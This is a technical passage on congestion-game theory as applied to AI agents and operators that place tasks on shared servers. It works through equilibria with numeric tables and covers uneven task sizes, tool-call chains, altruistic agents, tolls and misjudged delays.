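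There can still be two equilibria. With a = 1, b = 3 and N = 4, an operator's ideal number of detours is (12 + 5q)/14, where q is the number of tasks the other operator diverts. The ideal is 1.21 when q = 1 and 1.57 when q = 2, which round to one and two, so it is an equilibrium for both operators to divert one task or for both to divert two. Each operator's average delay is 50/16 minutes in the first equilibrium and 56/16 in the second, which is 4% and 17% more than the 48/16 minutes if neither diverted anything.

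The equilibrium the operators reach depends on where they start. If they begin with no detours and take turns adjusting, they stop at one detour each, but if they begin with all eight tasks crossing, they stop at two each. If one operator could commit to a number first, it would choose one, the other would do the same, and both would be better off than with two each.

The formula for p* gives at most two equilibria when a is less than 2b. For a = 1 and b = 3, there is one equilibrium if N is a multiple of three and two otherwise. In the example where each operator has four tasks, individual agents would do better than the operators. They could settle at no detours or at one per side, so their worst case would be 4% above the minimum, compared with 17% for the operators.

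### The borderline case

If a equals 2b, the two effects cancel, so each operator's ideal number of detours is N/8 whatever the other operator does. There is a single equilibrium unless N/8 lies exactly halfway between two whole numbers, as it does for 4, 12 or 20 tasks. In those cases, each operator has two equally good choices, and all four combinations are equilibria.

With a = 2, b = 1 and N = 4, an operator can divert no task or one, and its own average delay is the same either way. Diverting one raises the other operator's average delay by a quarter of a minute. Both operators average 1 minute if neither diverts a task and 1.25 minutes if each diverts one. A simple rule to keep tasks at home whenever an operator gains nothing by diverting them would select the best equilibrium without making either operator worse off.

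### A slow link: identical operators act differently

If a is greater than 2b, congestion on the link matters more, and each operator wants to divert less when the other diverts more. The two operators can then divert different amounts in equilibrium, although both have the same number of tasks, the same options and the same delays.

Let a = 10, b = 2 and N = 26. If the other operator diverts q tasks, the ideal number of detours is (52 − 6q)/28, which is 1.64 for q = 1 and 1.43 for q = 2. Rounded to whole tasks, an operator's best response is to divert two tasks if the other diverts one, and one if the other diverts two. The only equilibria have one operator diverting two tasks and the other diverting one. The table gives the average delay of the operator in each row, in units of 1/N², or 1/676 of a minute.

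| Own detours | Other diverts 0 | Other diverts 1 | Other diverts 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1352 | 1404 | 1456 |
| 1 | 1314 | 1372 | 1430 |
| 2 | 1304 | 1368 | 1432 |

At equilibrium, the operator with two detours has a cost of 1368 and the operator with one has a cost of 1430. Without detours, each would have a cost of 1352. The operator with two detours shifts a net load of one task to the other side, so its home server handles 25 tasks and the other handles 27.

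The private gains that lead to this outcome are very small compared with the harm. When both operators divert one task, an operator that switches to diverting two lowers its own cost by 4 units and raises the other's by 58. The other can't gain by doing the same, because diverting a second task would raise its own cost from 1430 to 1432.

Moving first is therefore an advantage. An operator that commits to two detours has a cost of 1368, because the other's best reply is one detour. If it lets the other commit first, its cost is 1430, about 4.5% more. Committing to three detours would raise the first operator's cost to 1392, because the other would still divert one task.

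Two operators that run the same software and update at the same moment never reach either equilibrium if they start by diverting the same number of tasks. If both divert one task, both switch to two, then both switch back to one, and the cycle repeats. To reach an equilibrium, they need to take turns, or at least react at different times.

Altman and Touati label this example b = 3, but their cost tables match b = 2. With b = 3 and 26 tasks, there is only one equilibrium, in which each operator diverts two tasks.

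The number of tasks matters just as much. With a = 10 and b = 2, the equilibria change as follows.

| Tasks per operator | Detours at equilibrium | Total cost above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 1 and 1 | 1.9% |
| 24 | 1 and 1, or 2 and 1 | 1.7% or 4.1% |
| 25 | 2 and 1 | 3.8% |
| 26 | 2 and 1 | 3.5% |
| 27 | 2 and 1, or 2 and 2 | 3.2% or 5.5% |
| 28 | 2 and 2 | 5.1% |

"2 and 1" stands for two equilibria, since either operator can be the one with two detours. From 28 to 40 tasks, the operators again behave alike. The non-symmetric equilibria return at 41 to 44 tasks, and then every 17 tasks. The operators and servers are the same at 27 and 28 tasks, and only the rounding of the ideal number of detours differs. Which operator ends up at a disadvantage in a particular case means little, and the disadvantage shouldn't be expected to last as workloads change.

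### Many small tasks

As N grows, rounding matters less and less, and each operator diverts a share of its tasks that approaches b/(3a + 2b). To find the cost, write x and y for the shares that the two operators divert. The sum of their average delays is

2b + a(x + y)² + 2b(x − y)².

With x = y = b/(3a + 2b), this is 2b + 4ax². Dividing by the minimum, 2b, gives

1 + 2ab/(3a + 2b)².

Altman and Touati print 1 + ab/(3a + 2b)², but the excess over 1 should be twice as large. They use 2ax² where their own formula for the total cost gives 4ax².

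The excess cost is still modest. It is largest when b is one and a half times a. A quarter of all tasks then cross the link, and the total cost is 1/12, or 8.3%, above the minimum. The excess is smaller when the link is much faster, since nearly half the tasks cross but lose little time doing so, and when it is much slower, since few tasks cross.

Small tasks keep individual agents from causing much waste on this network, but they don't do the same for operators. With a = 1, b = 3 and 100 tasks per operator, there are two equilibria. One has 33 detours per side and is 7.3% above the minimum, and the other has 34 and is 7.7% above it, so it hardly matters which one the operators reach. The waste comes from the operators' size, which does not change when their tasks become smaller.

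### Divisible traffic on other networks

In the limit, the operators can divide their traffic in any proportion, and this network has exactly one equilibrium. Harks's curvature condition implies that the same is true of every network with linear delays. With linear delays, the several equilibria above therefore arise only because tasks are indivisible. They can also vanish at particular task sizes. When bN/(3a + 2b) is a whole number, as with 17 tasks per operator when a = 10 and b = 2, the equilibrium for whole tasks is unique and coincides with the divisible one. *Equilibrium Computation in Resource Allocation Games* (2016) reports a similar correspondence for operators that split their work among single servers with linear delays. In that setting, the divisible equilibrium is also the only equilibrium of a suitably chosen game with whole packets.

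With steeper delays, whether the equilibrium is unique depends on the shape of the network. Bhaskar and colleagues identify which networks have a single equilibrium for every choice of delays from a broad class. For two operators, these are all networks except those that contain four nodes each linked to the other three, possibly through further nodes. With three or more types of operator, uniqueness can fail with a smaller pattern of five links, made up of two stages with two parallel links each and a link that bypasses both stages.

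A network of two servers joined by a link contains neither pattern. If the link had separate capacity in each direction, the theorem would guarantee a single equilibrium for any number of operators with divisible traffic. In Altman and Touati's model, traffic in both directions shares the link's capacity, so the theorem does not apply directly.

Harks and Timmermans construct an example on a triangle of two-way links with three operators, each of which must send one unit of traffic between a different pair of corners. Each operator can use the direct link or go round the other two sides. Operators have different cost functions for the same link. An operator's cost per unit is the cube of the load on its direct link, and one plus the load on each of the other two. If all three go direct, each has a cost of 1. If all three take the detour, every link carries two units and each operator has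 a cost of 6. Both arrangements are equilibria, even though operators can split their traffic between the two routes.

By contrast, Bhaskar and colleagues give a four-node example with two operators in which the two equilibria are almost the same. The load on most links differs by no more than five units out of several hundred. The total delays, calculated from the loads and delays they print, differ by less than 0.1%. The example proves that two operators can have more than one equilibrium, but the difference is too small for anyone running such a network to notice.

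Even without detours, there can be more than one equilibrium if a server's delay has a kink, a load at which it starts to rise faster. In another example by Harks and Timmermans, two operators have one unit of traffic each. Each has a private server whose delay is four times its load, and they share a third server. The shared server's delay equals its load up to a load of one, and beyond that it rises ten times as fast. In equilibrium, the operators fill the shared server exactly to the kink, and neither gains by adding or removing traffic. Any division in which each operator has between 7/18 and 11/18 of the shared server is an equilibrium. Harks and Timmermans give shares of one third and two thirds, which fall outside this range. At a division of 0.6 to 0.4, the operator with the larger share has a total delay of 1.24 and the other 1.84. Their combined delay is less than 3% above that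 of an even division, so the choice of division mainly affects fairness.

With smooth delays, Harks's uniqueness theorem rules out such cases when each task runs on a single server. It also rules them out for the other kinds of choices it covers, including spanning trees, which are minimal sets of links that connect a whole network. The theorem requires all the options for a task to use the same number of resources, so it does not cover a choice between one server and a server plus a link.

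Where several equilibria exist, finding an acceptable one can be hard. Bhaskar and Lolakapuri (2018) show in *Equilibrium Computation in Atomic Splittable Routing Games with Convex Cost Functions* that deciding whether any equilibrium keeps every operator's cost below a given limit is NP-hard on general networks. Operators may also fail to settle into an equilibrium. Harks's work on curvature studies operators that gradually shift traffic towards the routes with the lowest marginal cost to them. In a slightly smoothed version of this process, they always settle if the delays meet the curvature condition. With three operators and delays that grow like the sixth power of the load, some networks have an equilibrium that operators move away from after a small disturbance.

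### Two companies with a fleet each

The operator model fits two companies that each have a cluster and a fleet of agents and can send jobs to each other's cluster. Its most important assumption is that a company doesn't have to pay for the delay this causes. With 26 tasks each, a = 10 and b = 2, both companies would gain from agreeing not to divert any tasks. But a company that broke the agreement by diverting two tasks would lower its own average delay by 3.6% and raise the other's by 7.7%.

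A fee for each task sent across would solve the problem if the company paying it valued the fee as much as b minutes of delay for one task, which is the total delay that the first diverted task imposes on the other company. The only equilibrium would then have no detours, for any number of tasks and any speed of the link. A common scheduler that minimized the delay of both fleets would achieve the same result without payments.

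The model also assumes that each company controls its whole fleet. If a company's agents chose servers independently, the analysis with one agent per task would apply, and the outcome with no detours would be stable again. A central scheduler prevents a company's own agents from getting in each other's way, but it also lets the company shift load onto its neighbor, so it is not always an improvement.

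It is reasonable to assume that tasks can't be split when agent jobs must keep their files and working memory on one machine. A company that can move parts of a job, or that has hundreds of small jobs, is closer to the divisible case, where the choice among equilibria matters little on this network. Both companies must also care about delay in the same way. If one runs interactive assistants and the other runs overnight batches, the same queue affects them differently. This is the situation in the triangle of Harks and Timmermans, where the worse equilibrium had six times the cost of the better one.

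The assumption that delays rise in proportion to load is the most doubtful one for busy clusters. Removing a task from a nearly saturated server helps the remaining tasks much more than removing one from a lightly loaded server, so a company has a stronger reason to divert work. The diverted task also does correspondingly more harm where it arrives. The 8.3% limit on the waste holds only under the proportional assumption.

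## Tasks of unequal size

Every task so far has had the same size, but one agent may look up a single fact while another spends hours rewriting a program. Theorists model such differences with weighted congestion games, in which the delay on a server or link depends on its load, now defined as the total size of the tasks that use it. When tasks differ in size, identical servers can have a harmful equilibrium, which is impossible when tasks are equal and each can use any server. Some networks then have no equilibrium, so agents that keep reacting to one another never settle.

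### Four tasks on two identical servers

Suppose tasks of sizes 2, 2, 1 and 1 run on two identical servers. Each task has its own agent, and its delay in minutes equals the total size of the tasks on its server. There are five possible assignments if we treat assignments as the same when they differ only by swapping the servers or swapping tasks of the same size.

| First server | Second server | Delays | Effect of a single move | Equilibrium |
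|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 3 and 3 | A size-1 task would wait 4, a size-2 task 5 | yes |
| 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 4 and 2 | A size-2 task would still wait 4, a size-1 task 5 | yes |
| 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 4 and 2 | A size-1 task would wait 3 instead of 4 | no |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1 | 5 and 1 | The size-1 task on the first server would wait 2 instead of 5 | no |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | – | 6 | Any task would wait 1 or 2 instead of 6 | no |

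The longest delay is 3 minutes in the first equilibrium and 4 in the second. The four delays add up to 12 minutes in both, because in the second the small tasks save as much time as the large ones lose. The difference therefore matters mainly to someone who needs all four results, such as an agent that has split a project among four others. It also matters to an operator that weights each delay by the size of the task, since the weighted total is 18 in the first equilibrium and 20 in the second.

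When the small tasks have size 1, the second equilibrium depends on a tie, because a task of size 2 would wait 4 minutes on either server. If the small tasks have size 1.1 instead, both equilibria remain without the tie. In the second, a task of size 2 that switched servers would wait 4.2 minutes instead of 4. Agents can easily reach this second equilibrium. If the tasks arrive in the order 2, 1.1, 1.1, 2 and each takes the server where it will wait least, both large tasks end up on the same server.

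In the network with a transfer link, two agents could escape a bad equilibrium by moving together, but that doesn't work here. Exchanging a large task for a small one would bring all four delays to 3.1 minutes. The agents with small tasks would refuse, because their current delay is only 2.2 minutes. To get the even split, a scheduler would have to impose it.

Gairing, Lücking and colleagues (2005) report in *Nash Equilibria, the Price of Anarchy and the Fully Mixed Nash Equilibrium Conjecture* that, on m identical servers, the longest delay at an equilibrium is at most 2 − 2/(m + 1) times the lowest achievable. This bound is 4/3 for two servers, which the tasks of sizes 2, 2, 1 and 1 reach, and nearly 2 for many servers. If the servers differ in speed, the worst ratio grows slowly with the number of servers. If some tasks can run only on certain servers, no constant limits the ratio, even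 when the servers are identical.

### Two tasks that never settle

Fotakis, Kontogiannis and Spirakis showed in *Selfish unsplittable flows* (2005) that a network may have no equilibrium when tasks are unequal in size, even if they all have the same start and destination. Milchtaich gives a version that is easy to check in *Network Topology and Equilibrium Existence in Weighted Network Congestion Games* (2015). In his example, a small task of size 1 and a large task of size 2 travel from a start to a destination, with two possible stops, U and V, on the way.

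| Link | Delay at load x |
|---|---|
| Start to U | 9x²/8 |
| Start to V | 27 |
| U to V | 15x |
| U to end | 32 |
| V to end | 5x |
| Start to end | 31x |

There are four routes: through U, through V, through U and then V, and direct. Whichever route the large task takes, the small task does best on the direct route or the one through both U and V. When the small task uses either of those, the large task does best through U alone or V alone. So only four assignments could be equilibria. The table gives the small task's delay first, then the large task's.

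| | Large task through U | Large task through V |
|---|---|---|
| Small task direct | 31 and 36.5 | 31 and 37 |
| Small task through U and V | 30.125 and 42.125 | 31.125 and 42 |

The small task starts on the direct link and the large one on the route through U. The small task switches to the long route, which cuts its delay from 31 to 30.125. This slows the large task, which switches to V and cuts its delay from 42.125 to 42. That switch raises the small task's delay to 31.125, so it returns to the direct link, where its delay is 31. The large task then returns to U, which cuts its delay from 37 to 36.5, and the cycle repeats.

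On the long route, the small task always shares one link with the large task. Sharing the link from the start to U delays the small task by 9 minutes and the large task by 5.625. Sharing the link from V to the end delays the small task by 10 minutes and the large task by 5. The small task therefore prefers to share the first link and the large task prefers to share the second, so whenever one agent moves, the other then wants to move too.

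A small change in one coefficient would give this example an equilibrium. If 9/8 were 10/9, about 1% lower, the large task would wait 42 minutes either way and could stay on the route through U. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-complete, as it is for operators that place whole tasks, and Milchtaich shows that this holds even for two agents.

Endless switching may add little delay. Averaged over the four assignments in the cycle, the two delays add up to 70.2 minutes, 4% more than the lowest possible sum of 67.5. Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta (2005), in *Sink Equilibria and Convergence*, propose this kind of average as a measure for games without an equilibrium. They calculate the expected total delay over a set of assignments that agents never leave once they reach it, assuming that a randomly chosen agent makes its best move at each step. At least one such set always exists. If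 delays are polynomials of the load, they prove that the ratio of this expected total to the minimum has an upper limit that depends only on the degree of the polynomials. Their measure leaves out the overhead of switching itself, which could be substantial for an agent that has to move its files each time.

Agents that ignored savings below 1% would stop after at most two moves in this example. A threshold this small does not make agents stop in every game. *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (2020) cites earlier examples of two-agent games with polynomial delays in which some agent can always cut its cost by a factor of about 1.15. When delays are polynomials of degree d, there is always an assignment in which no agent can cut its cost by more than a factor of d.

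### Which delays guarantee an equilibrium

The cycle depends on the quadratic delay on the link from the start to U. If a link's delay rises by a minutes per unit of load, a task of size v delays a task of size w by av minutes. Multiplying this by the size of the delayed task gives avw, which is the same whichever of the two tasks is delayed. On the link from V to the end, for example, the small task loses 10 minutes and the large one 5, so both losses are 10 after weighting by size. On the quadratic link, the weighted losses are 9 for the small task and 11.25 for the large one.

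When delays are linear, this symmetry gives unequal tasks a potential. Tasks again arrive one after another, but the potential now sums each task's delay at arrival multiplied by its size. Every pair of tasks on a link adds avw to the total whichever came first, so the order of arrival doesn't matter. When a task moves, the potential changes by the task's size times the change in its delay, so improving moves end at an equilibrium, as they do for equal tasks. Fotakis and colleagues proved that every network with linear delays has an equilibrium. Awerbuch and colleagues find that the price of anarchy is only slightly higher than with equal tasks, rising from 2.5 to about 2.618.

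*On the Existence of Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (Harks and Klimm, 2012) proves that if tasks may combine resources in any way and there are three or more agents, only two families of continuous delays always produce an equilibrium. Either all delays are linear, possibly with a constant added, or all have the form a·exp(φx) + b with the same growth rate φ. The queue-like delay 1/(u − x), where u is the server's capacity, is in neither family, so three agents can lack an equilibrium even if every resource has the same queue-like delay. With two agents, identical queue-like delays still guarantee an equilibrium.

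Even when an equilibrium exists, delays that rise steeply with load can make every equilibrium much worse than the best possible assignment of tasks. *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games* (2018) shows that when delays are polynomials of degree d, the ratio of total delay in the best equilibrium to the minimum total delay can grow exponentially with d, even if each task uses a single server. When all tasks are the same size, this ratio is at most d + 1.

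### One server per task

If each task runs on a single server, an equilibrium exists for any task sizes and any delays that never fall with load. Milchtaich proves this by listing the delays of all tasks from longest to shortest. When an agent moves its task to shorten its delay, it slows only the tasks on the new server. Those tasks now have the same delay as the moved task, which is shorter than the moved task's old delay. The move therefore removes one long delay from the list, and every delay that rose is still shorter than the one removed. Each move produces a list that comes earlier in dictionary order, comparing from the first entry on, so the moves must end.

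The proof also covers tasks that can use only certain servers. According to Harks and Klimm, an equilibrium still exists when a task's size depends on the server, as it might if one server already held the task's files. Milchtaich (2009), in *Weighted Congestion Games With Separable Preferences*, finds that when agents differ both in task size and in which servers they prefer, whether an equilibrium exists depends on the exact form of the preferences.

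When every task can use every server, a scheduler can find an equilibrium by placing the tasks one at a time, largest first, each where it will wait least. If the newest task wouldn't wait less on another server, neither would the larger tasks beside it, since they would add more load to any server they joined. In the example with tasks of sizes 2, 2, 1.1 and 1.1, this rule gives the even split. But the scheduler must know the sizes in advance, and an agent often can't tell how long its task will take.

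The order of moves also affects how quickly agents settle. Gairing and colleagues report that on identical servers, agents settle after at most one move per task if the largest task that could do better elsewhere always moves next, to its best server. In other orders, the number of moves can grow exponentially with the number of servers. By their formula, at least one case with 100 tasks on 11 servers takes 1,377 moves or more, even though each agent always picks its best server.

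These assumptions fit interchangeable servers well. Each task runs on one machine and usually slows down as that machine's load grows. A long task takes longer than a short one on the same server, but the proof still works if a busy server slows all its tasks by the same factor, because each agent then prefers the server with the smallest factor. A server that runs tasks in order of arrival doesn't fit the assumptions, because a new task doesn't delay those ahead of it.

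### Operators that place several tasks

*On the Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Integer–Splittable Weighted Congestion Games* (Tran-Thanh, Polukarov and colleagues, 2011) studies operators that have different numbers of equal-sized tasks and place each task on a single server.

They give an example with two identical servers and no equilibrium. A task takes 3, 8, 10 or 12 minutes when its server has one, two, three or four tasks. One operator has three tasks and the other has one. The larger operator minimizes its total delay, at 23 minutes, by putting two tasks on the smaller operator's server and one on the other server. Its total would be 24 minutes with one task on the smaller operator's server, 30 with none and 36 with all three. The smaller operator's task then takes 10 minutes but would take 8 on the other server, so the smaller operator moves it. The larger operator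 rearranges its tasks to restore the previous pattern, and the smaller operator moves again.

The problem arises because a second task on a server adds five minutes to the delay, but a third or fourth adds only two. Delays on the right-hand road in Rosenthal's example with a dispatcher follow a similar pattern, at 0, 6 and 7 for one, two and three vehicles. Tran-Thanh and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if delays rise with load, each additional task adds at least as much delay as the one before, and operators can spread their tasks freely over the servers open to them. Servers close to saturation meet the first two conditions.

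Their proof uses moves of a single task, since under these conditions an operator that can improve its placement can do so by moving just one. After such a move, the next operator to move takes a task from the server that gained one or adds a task to the server that lost one. Tran-Thanh and colleagues show that after a suitable chain of these moves, no operator can save more by its best single move than it could at the start, and at least one can save less or has fewer moves that save as much. Repeating these chains leads to an equilibrium.

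The order of moves matters here too. In another of their examples, two operators with 14 and 36 tasks share five servers. The operators can make seven moves, each of which shifts one task and benefits the operator that makes it, and end up back where they started. So even though an equilibrium exists, operators that accept any improvement may not reach it.

Later work covers operators that face different delays on the same server. *Equilibrium Computation in Resource Allocation Games* describes an algorithm by Harks and co-authors that finds an equilibrium when each operator has its own convex delays. The paper adds a faster method for when these delays are linear. This method places tasks in large bundles, then repeatedly halves the bundles and corrects the placement by moving single bundles. All these results require tasks of the same size, so they do not cover an operator with a mix of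 long and short tasks.

### Chains of tool calls

An agent may call a search tool, then a database and then a program that runs code, and its total delay is the sum of the delays at each. If it can choose a server for each tool independently, an equilibrium still exists. Milchtaich proves this by treating each stage as a separate choice among parallel servers and combining an equilibrium from each stage. No agent can gain by switching servers at several stages at once, because its delays at the different stages add up.

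Agents can still keep switching servers without ever settling. Milchtaich gives an example with two stages, two servers per stage, and tasks of sizes 1 and 2. The delay in minutes is the square root of the load at the first stage and 0.35 times the load at the second. If the tasks share a server only at the first stage, the small task waits 2.08 minutes. By switching servers at both stages, it shares only at the second and waits 2.05 minutes. The large task can then shorten its own wait by switching at both stages, after which they again share only at the first. This cycle can repeat forever, although the small task could have avoided the large one at both stages and waited only 1.35 minutes. If agents reconsidered one stage at a time, the proof for single servers would apply to each stage and the moves would end.

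Choices at different stages may also depend on each other. If every provider offers a complete package of tools and the packages do not overlap, choosing a package is like choosing a single server. If the packages partly overlap, there may be no equilibrium. Harks and Klimm construct a case with six resources, each with a delay in minutes equal to the cube of its load. A task of size 1 uses either resources 1, 2 and 3 or resources 4, 5 and 6. A task of size 2 uses either 1, 2 and 4 or 3, 5 and 6. A third task, of size 1, always uses 3 and 4. When the first two tasks share two resources, the small task waits 62 minutes and the large one 81. When they share only one, the third task uses it too, and they wait 66 and 80 minutes. There is no equilibrium because the large task can always shorten its wait by switching when they share two resources, and the small task can do so when they share one.

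Milchtaich identifies exactly which networks with one start and one destination always have an equilibrium, for all task sizes and all delays that never fall with load. They are parallel links, four small networks obtained by reattaching the ends of one of three parallel links, and any of these joined in series. The guarantee still holds if some links are closed to some tasks, provided that smaller tasks have at least as many permitted routes as larger ones. For the four small networks, he converts the game into an equivalent one on three parallel links. Every other network contains one of six basic patterns, and he gives an example without an equilibrium for each pattern. Adding a single link to any of the four small networks removes the guarantee.

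Harks and Klimm cite a more general condition by Ackermann and co-authors, which does not require tool choices to look like routes through a network. Under this condition, each agent's options form the bases of a matroid. Roughly, an agent can get from any permitted set of resources to any other by swapping one resource at a time, with every set along the way also permitted. Choosing a server independently at each stage meets this condition, but the overlapping packages above do not. When the options don't meet it, some combination of task sizes and delays has no equilibrium. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games with Complementarities and Beyond* (2024) extends the guarantee of an equilibrium to costs that combine in ways other than a sum. These include bottleneck costs, where only the slowest resource counts, as for an agent that calls several tools at once and waits for the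 last answer.

All these models treat a task as if it used every resource in its chain at the same time. That is reasonable for agents that repeat the same chain, since the load on each tool is then fairly steady. But an agent that calls each tool once has left the first server by the time it reaches the last, so the loads change while its chain runs. In that case, the lack of an equilibrium in the model is only weak evidence that real agents would keep switching.

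## Agents whose objective differs from the shared cost

So far, we have assumed that each agent minimizes its own delay, that each operator minimizes the delay of its own tasks, and that neither makes mistakes. AI agents may depart from these assumptions in three ways. An agent may care partly about other agents' tasks, perhaps because a developer told it to serve the whole fleet. It may misjudge how long a server or a link will take. Or it may accept a choice whose delay is within a factor 1 + ε of the best available, for a small ε such as 0.01. In the network with a transfer link, the bad equilibria remain when agents share a common goal. A small misjudgment can remove the worst of these equilibria, and a small tolerance can bring it back.

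### A common goal

In that network, where N tasks arrive at each server, selfish agents can get stuck with up to b/(2a) detours from each side. Now let every agent minimize the total delay of all tasks. If p tasks cross from A to B and q cross from B to A, the total that Altman and Touati derive is

2bN + a(p + q)²/N + 2b(p − q)²/N.

The second term is the time that tasks spend on the link, and the third is the cost of unequal loads on the servers. With k detours from each side, the total is 2bN + 4ak²/N. If one agent brings its task home, the link carries 2k − 1 tasks, but one server now has two tasks more than the other. The agent leaves its task where it is if

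4ak² ≤ a(2k − 1)² + 2b, or k ≤ b/(2a) + 1/4.

No agent would send another task across, because that would raise both terms. Unequal numbers of detours are never stable, because an agent on the side with more detours could lower both terms by bringing its task back. With a = 1, b = 10 and N = 5, the limit is 5.25 instead of 5, so all six load patterns in the earlier example stay stable under a common goal.

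The extra quarter in the limit can even make the outcome worse. Suppose the servers are 4% faster, so that b = 9.6. Selfish agents then stop at four detours per side, 13% above the minimum. At five per side, a selfish agent would return home because it would wait 11.52 minutes instead of 11.6. An agent that minimizes the total would stay, because returning would save 3.8 minutes on the link but add 3.84 minutes at the servers. Agents with a common goal can therefore remain at five detours per side, 21% above the minimum.

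Partial concern for others changes little here. If an agent adds α times everyone else's delay to its own, with α between 0 and 1, the limit is b/(2a) + α/(2 + 2α).

The same thing happens in congestion games generally. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, cite a bound by Caragiannis and co-authors for linear delays and equal tasks. The price of anarchy is (5 + 4α)/(2 + α), which rises from 2.5 for selfish agents (α = 0) to 3 for agents with a common goal (α = 1). An agent that cares about others refuses some moves that would benefit only itself, so more assignments become stable, both good and bad. The best equilibrium improves for the same reason. Chen and colleagues prove that the price of stability is at most 2/(1 + α), so it is 1 when α is 1.

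When every task can run on any of several parallel servers, however, the price of anarchy falls as agents become more altruistic. It equals 4/(3 + α), where α is 0 for selfish agents and 1 for fully altruistic ones, so it drops from 4/3 to 1. Chen and colleagues also show that a few altruists help. If half the agents care only about the total cost and the other half only about their own, the ratio is at most 1.2. The harm from a common goal therefore depends on overlapping routes or on restrictions on where tasks may run.

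Agents may also care about some agents and not others, as when several companies' agents share servers and each helps only those from its own company. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (Bilò, 2013) shows that the price of anarchy can then reach 17/3, or about 5.67, even if no agent cares more about another than about itself. That is worse than when agents care about everyone or about no one. An equilibrium always exists if every two agents care equally about each other. Otherwise, a game with as few as three agents may have no equilibrium.

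A mix of altruistic and selfish agents can be harmful even when no single agent affects the delay. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2020) shows that, in the worst case, such a mix does worse than entirely selfish traffic. When delays rise very steeply, a very small selfish share is enough to cause this, even on a network with three links.

### Tolls

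A server operator could charge agents for the delay they cause others instead of changing what the agents care about. On a resource with x users and delay d(x), each agent would pay a toll of (x − 1)[d(x) − d(x − 1)], the total delay it adds for the others. When each agent's traffic is infinitesimal, the corresponding toll makes every equilibrium optimal.

When tasks cannot be split, this toll has the same weakness as a common goal, because it makes each agent act as if it were minimizing the total. In the example with b = 10, when all ten tasks cross the link, each detoured task waits 12 minutes and pays tolls worth 9.8 minutes. If one task alone returned home, it would still wait 12 minutes, but its toll would rise to 10 minutes, so it stays on the detour. All six load patterns remain stable.

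*Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) compares this toll with alternatives. The table gives the price of anarchy, counting only delays, not payments.

| Toll | Linear delays | Cubic delays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 41.54 |
| Equal to the harm done to others | 3.00 | 57.36 |
| Best fixed toll on each resource | 2.15 | 18.36 |
| Best toll that varies with load | 2.012 | 15.55 |

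The tolls in the last two rows depend only on each resource's own delay curve. An operator that knew the whole network could do slightly better with an earlier method, which achieves a ratio of 2 for linear delays. Paccagnan and colleagues note that an earlier paper showed that the toll equal to the harm becomes optimal as the number of agents grows, if the network stays fixed. In their own worst cases, the network changes with the number of agents.

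A fixed toll works well in the network with a transfer link. Suppose the toll for each crossing is equivalent to 1.7 minutes of delay. If one agent from each side takes a detour, each waits 10.4 minutes and pays the toll, for a total equivalent to 12.1 minutes. Either agent would rather wait 12 minutes at home. With this toll, the only equilibrium has no detours.

But the same toll discourages useful crossings. If seven tasks arrive at A and three at B, two tasks should cross from A to B. With the toll, only one does, and the total is 3.4% above the minimum, still better than the worst equilibrium without a toll, which is 12% above the minimum.

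### Operators that care about each other

Two operators with divisible traffic can have several equilibria if each gives enough weight to the other's cost. Azad, Altman and El-Azouzi (2008), in *From Altruism to Non-Cooperation in Routing Games*, computed equilibria for two servers joined by a separate link in each direction. Each operator has one unit of traffic, which arrives at its own server. A server's delay in minutes equals its load, and crossing either link takes half a minute at any load. Each operator gives weight α to the other's cost and 1 − α to its own.

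When α is 0, there is a single equilibrium, in which each operator sends a quarter of its traffic across and has a delay of 1.125 minutes. As α rises, they send less. From α = 1/3 onwards, sending nothing across is an equilibrium, with a delay of 1 minute each. Above α = 0.6, there are two more equilibria. In one, both operators send everything across and have a delay of 1.5 minutes. In the other, each sends an intermediate share (58% at α = 0.8), and operators that take turns responding move away from it. If one operator stays selfish, three equilibria appear only when the other's α exceeds 0.9.

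When α is above 0.5, an operator gives more weight to the other operator's delay than to its own. If operator B has moved all its traffic to operator A's server, A sends its own traffic elsewhere to free up that server, and B does the same for A. A developer who asked agents to value all tasks equally would not produce this behavior. Azad and colleagues note that on parallel links the equilibrium is unique if every α is below 0.5.

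An operator can sometimes lower its own delay by giving weight to the other operator's delay. Azad and colleagues associate this paradox with multiple equilibria, but it also occurs on their network when the equilibrium is unique. Suppose one operator stays selfish while the other becomes more cooperative, raising its α from 0 to 0.375. The cooperative operator then halves the share of traffic it sends across. The selfish operator responds by sending less across too, and the cooperative operator's delay falls from 1.125 to 1.109 minutes.

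### Misjudged delays

Suppose the ten agents with one task each believe that the transfer link is 1% slower than it is. When all ten tasks cross, a detour takes 12 minutes, but an agent expects it to take 12.02 and believes that it would wait 12 at home, so it returns. As with a link that really is slower, the worst remaining equilibrium has four detours per side and is 12.8% above the minimum instead of 20%.

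One agent's mistake is enough to move the system from one stable state to another. If five tasks from each server are running on the other, and one agent mistakenly moves its task from B back to A, then A has six tasks and B has four. Each task that crossed from B to A now waits 13.8 minutes but would wait 10 on B, so another agent soon has good reason to move its task back. Once it does, four tasks from each server are running on the other, and the system is stable again.

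The other equilibria are much more robust. An agent has to overestimate the link's delay by a certain factor before it gives up its detour:

| Detours from each side | Excess over the minimum | Extra wait if one task returns alone | Overestimate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 1.6 minutes | more than 5 times |
| 2 | 3.2% | 1.2 minutes | more than 2.5 times |
| 3 | 7.2% | 0.8 minutes | more than 1.67 times |
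| 4 | 12.8% | 0.4 minutes | more than 1.25 times |
| 5 | 20% | none | any |

Errors in the opposite direction do harm. Agents that believe the link is 1% faster than it is strictly prefer to stay in the equilibrium with five detours per side. If the link were actually half a percent slower, that equilibrium would not exist for agents with correct beliefs, but it would still exist for agents with this error.

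The tie at five detours per side resembles the indifference that Hill and colleagues found in worst-case games. Their stability margin measures how firmly agents hold to an equilibrium. It is the sum of the extra costs each agent would face by switching alone to its choice in the best assignment, divided by the total delay at the equilibrium. The margin is zero in the worst cases and 2.8% in the example above with four detours per side. Hill and colleagues' upper bounds on the price of anarchy, with and without tolls, fall as the margin grows. They conclude that worst-case equilibria are probably rare, and that agents can avoid them by choosing at random between equally good options.

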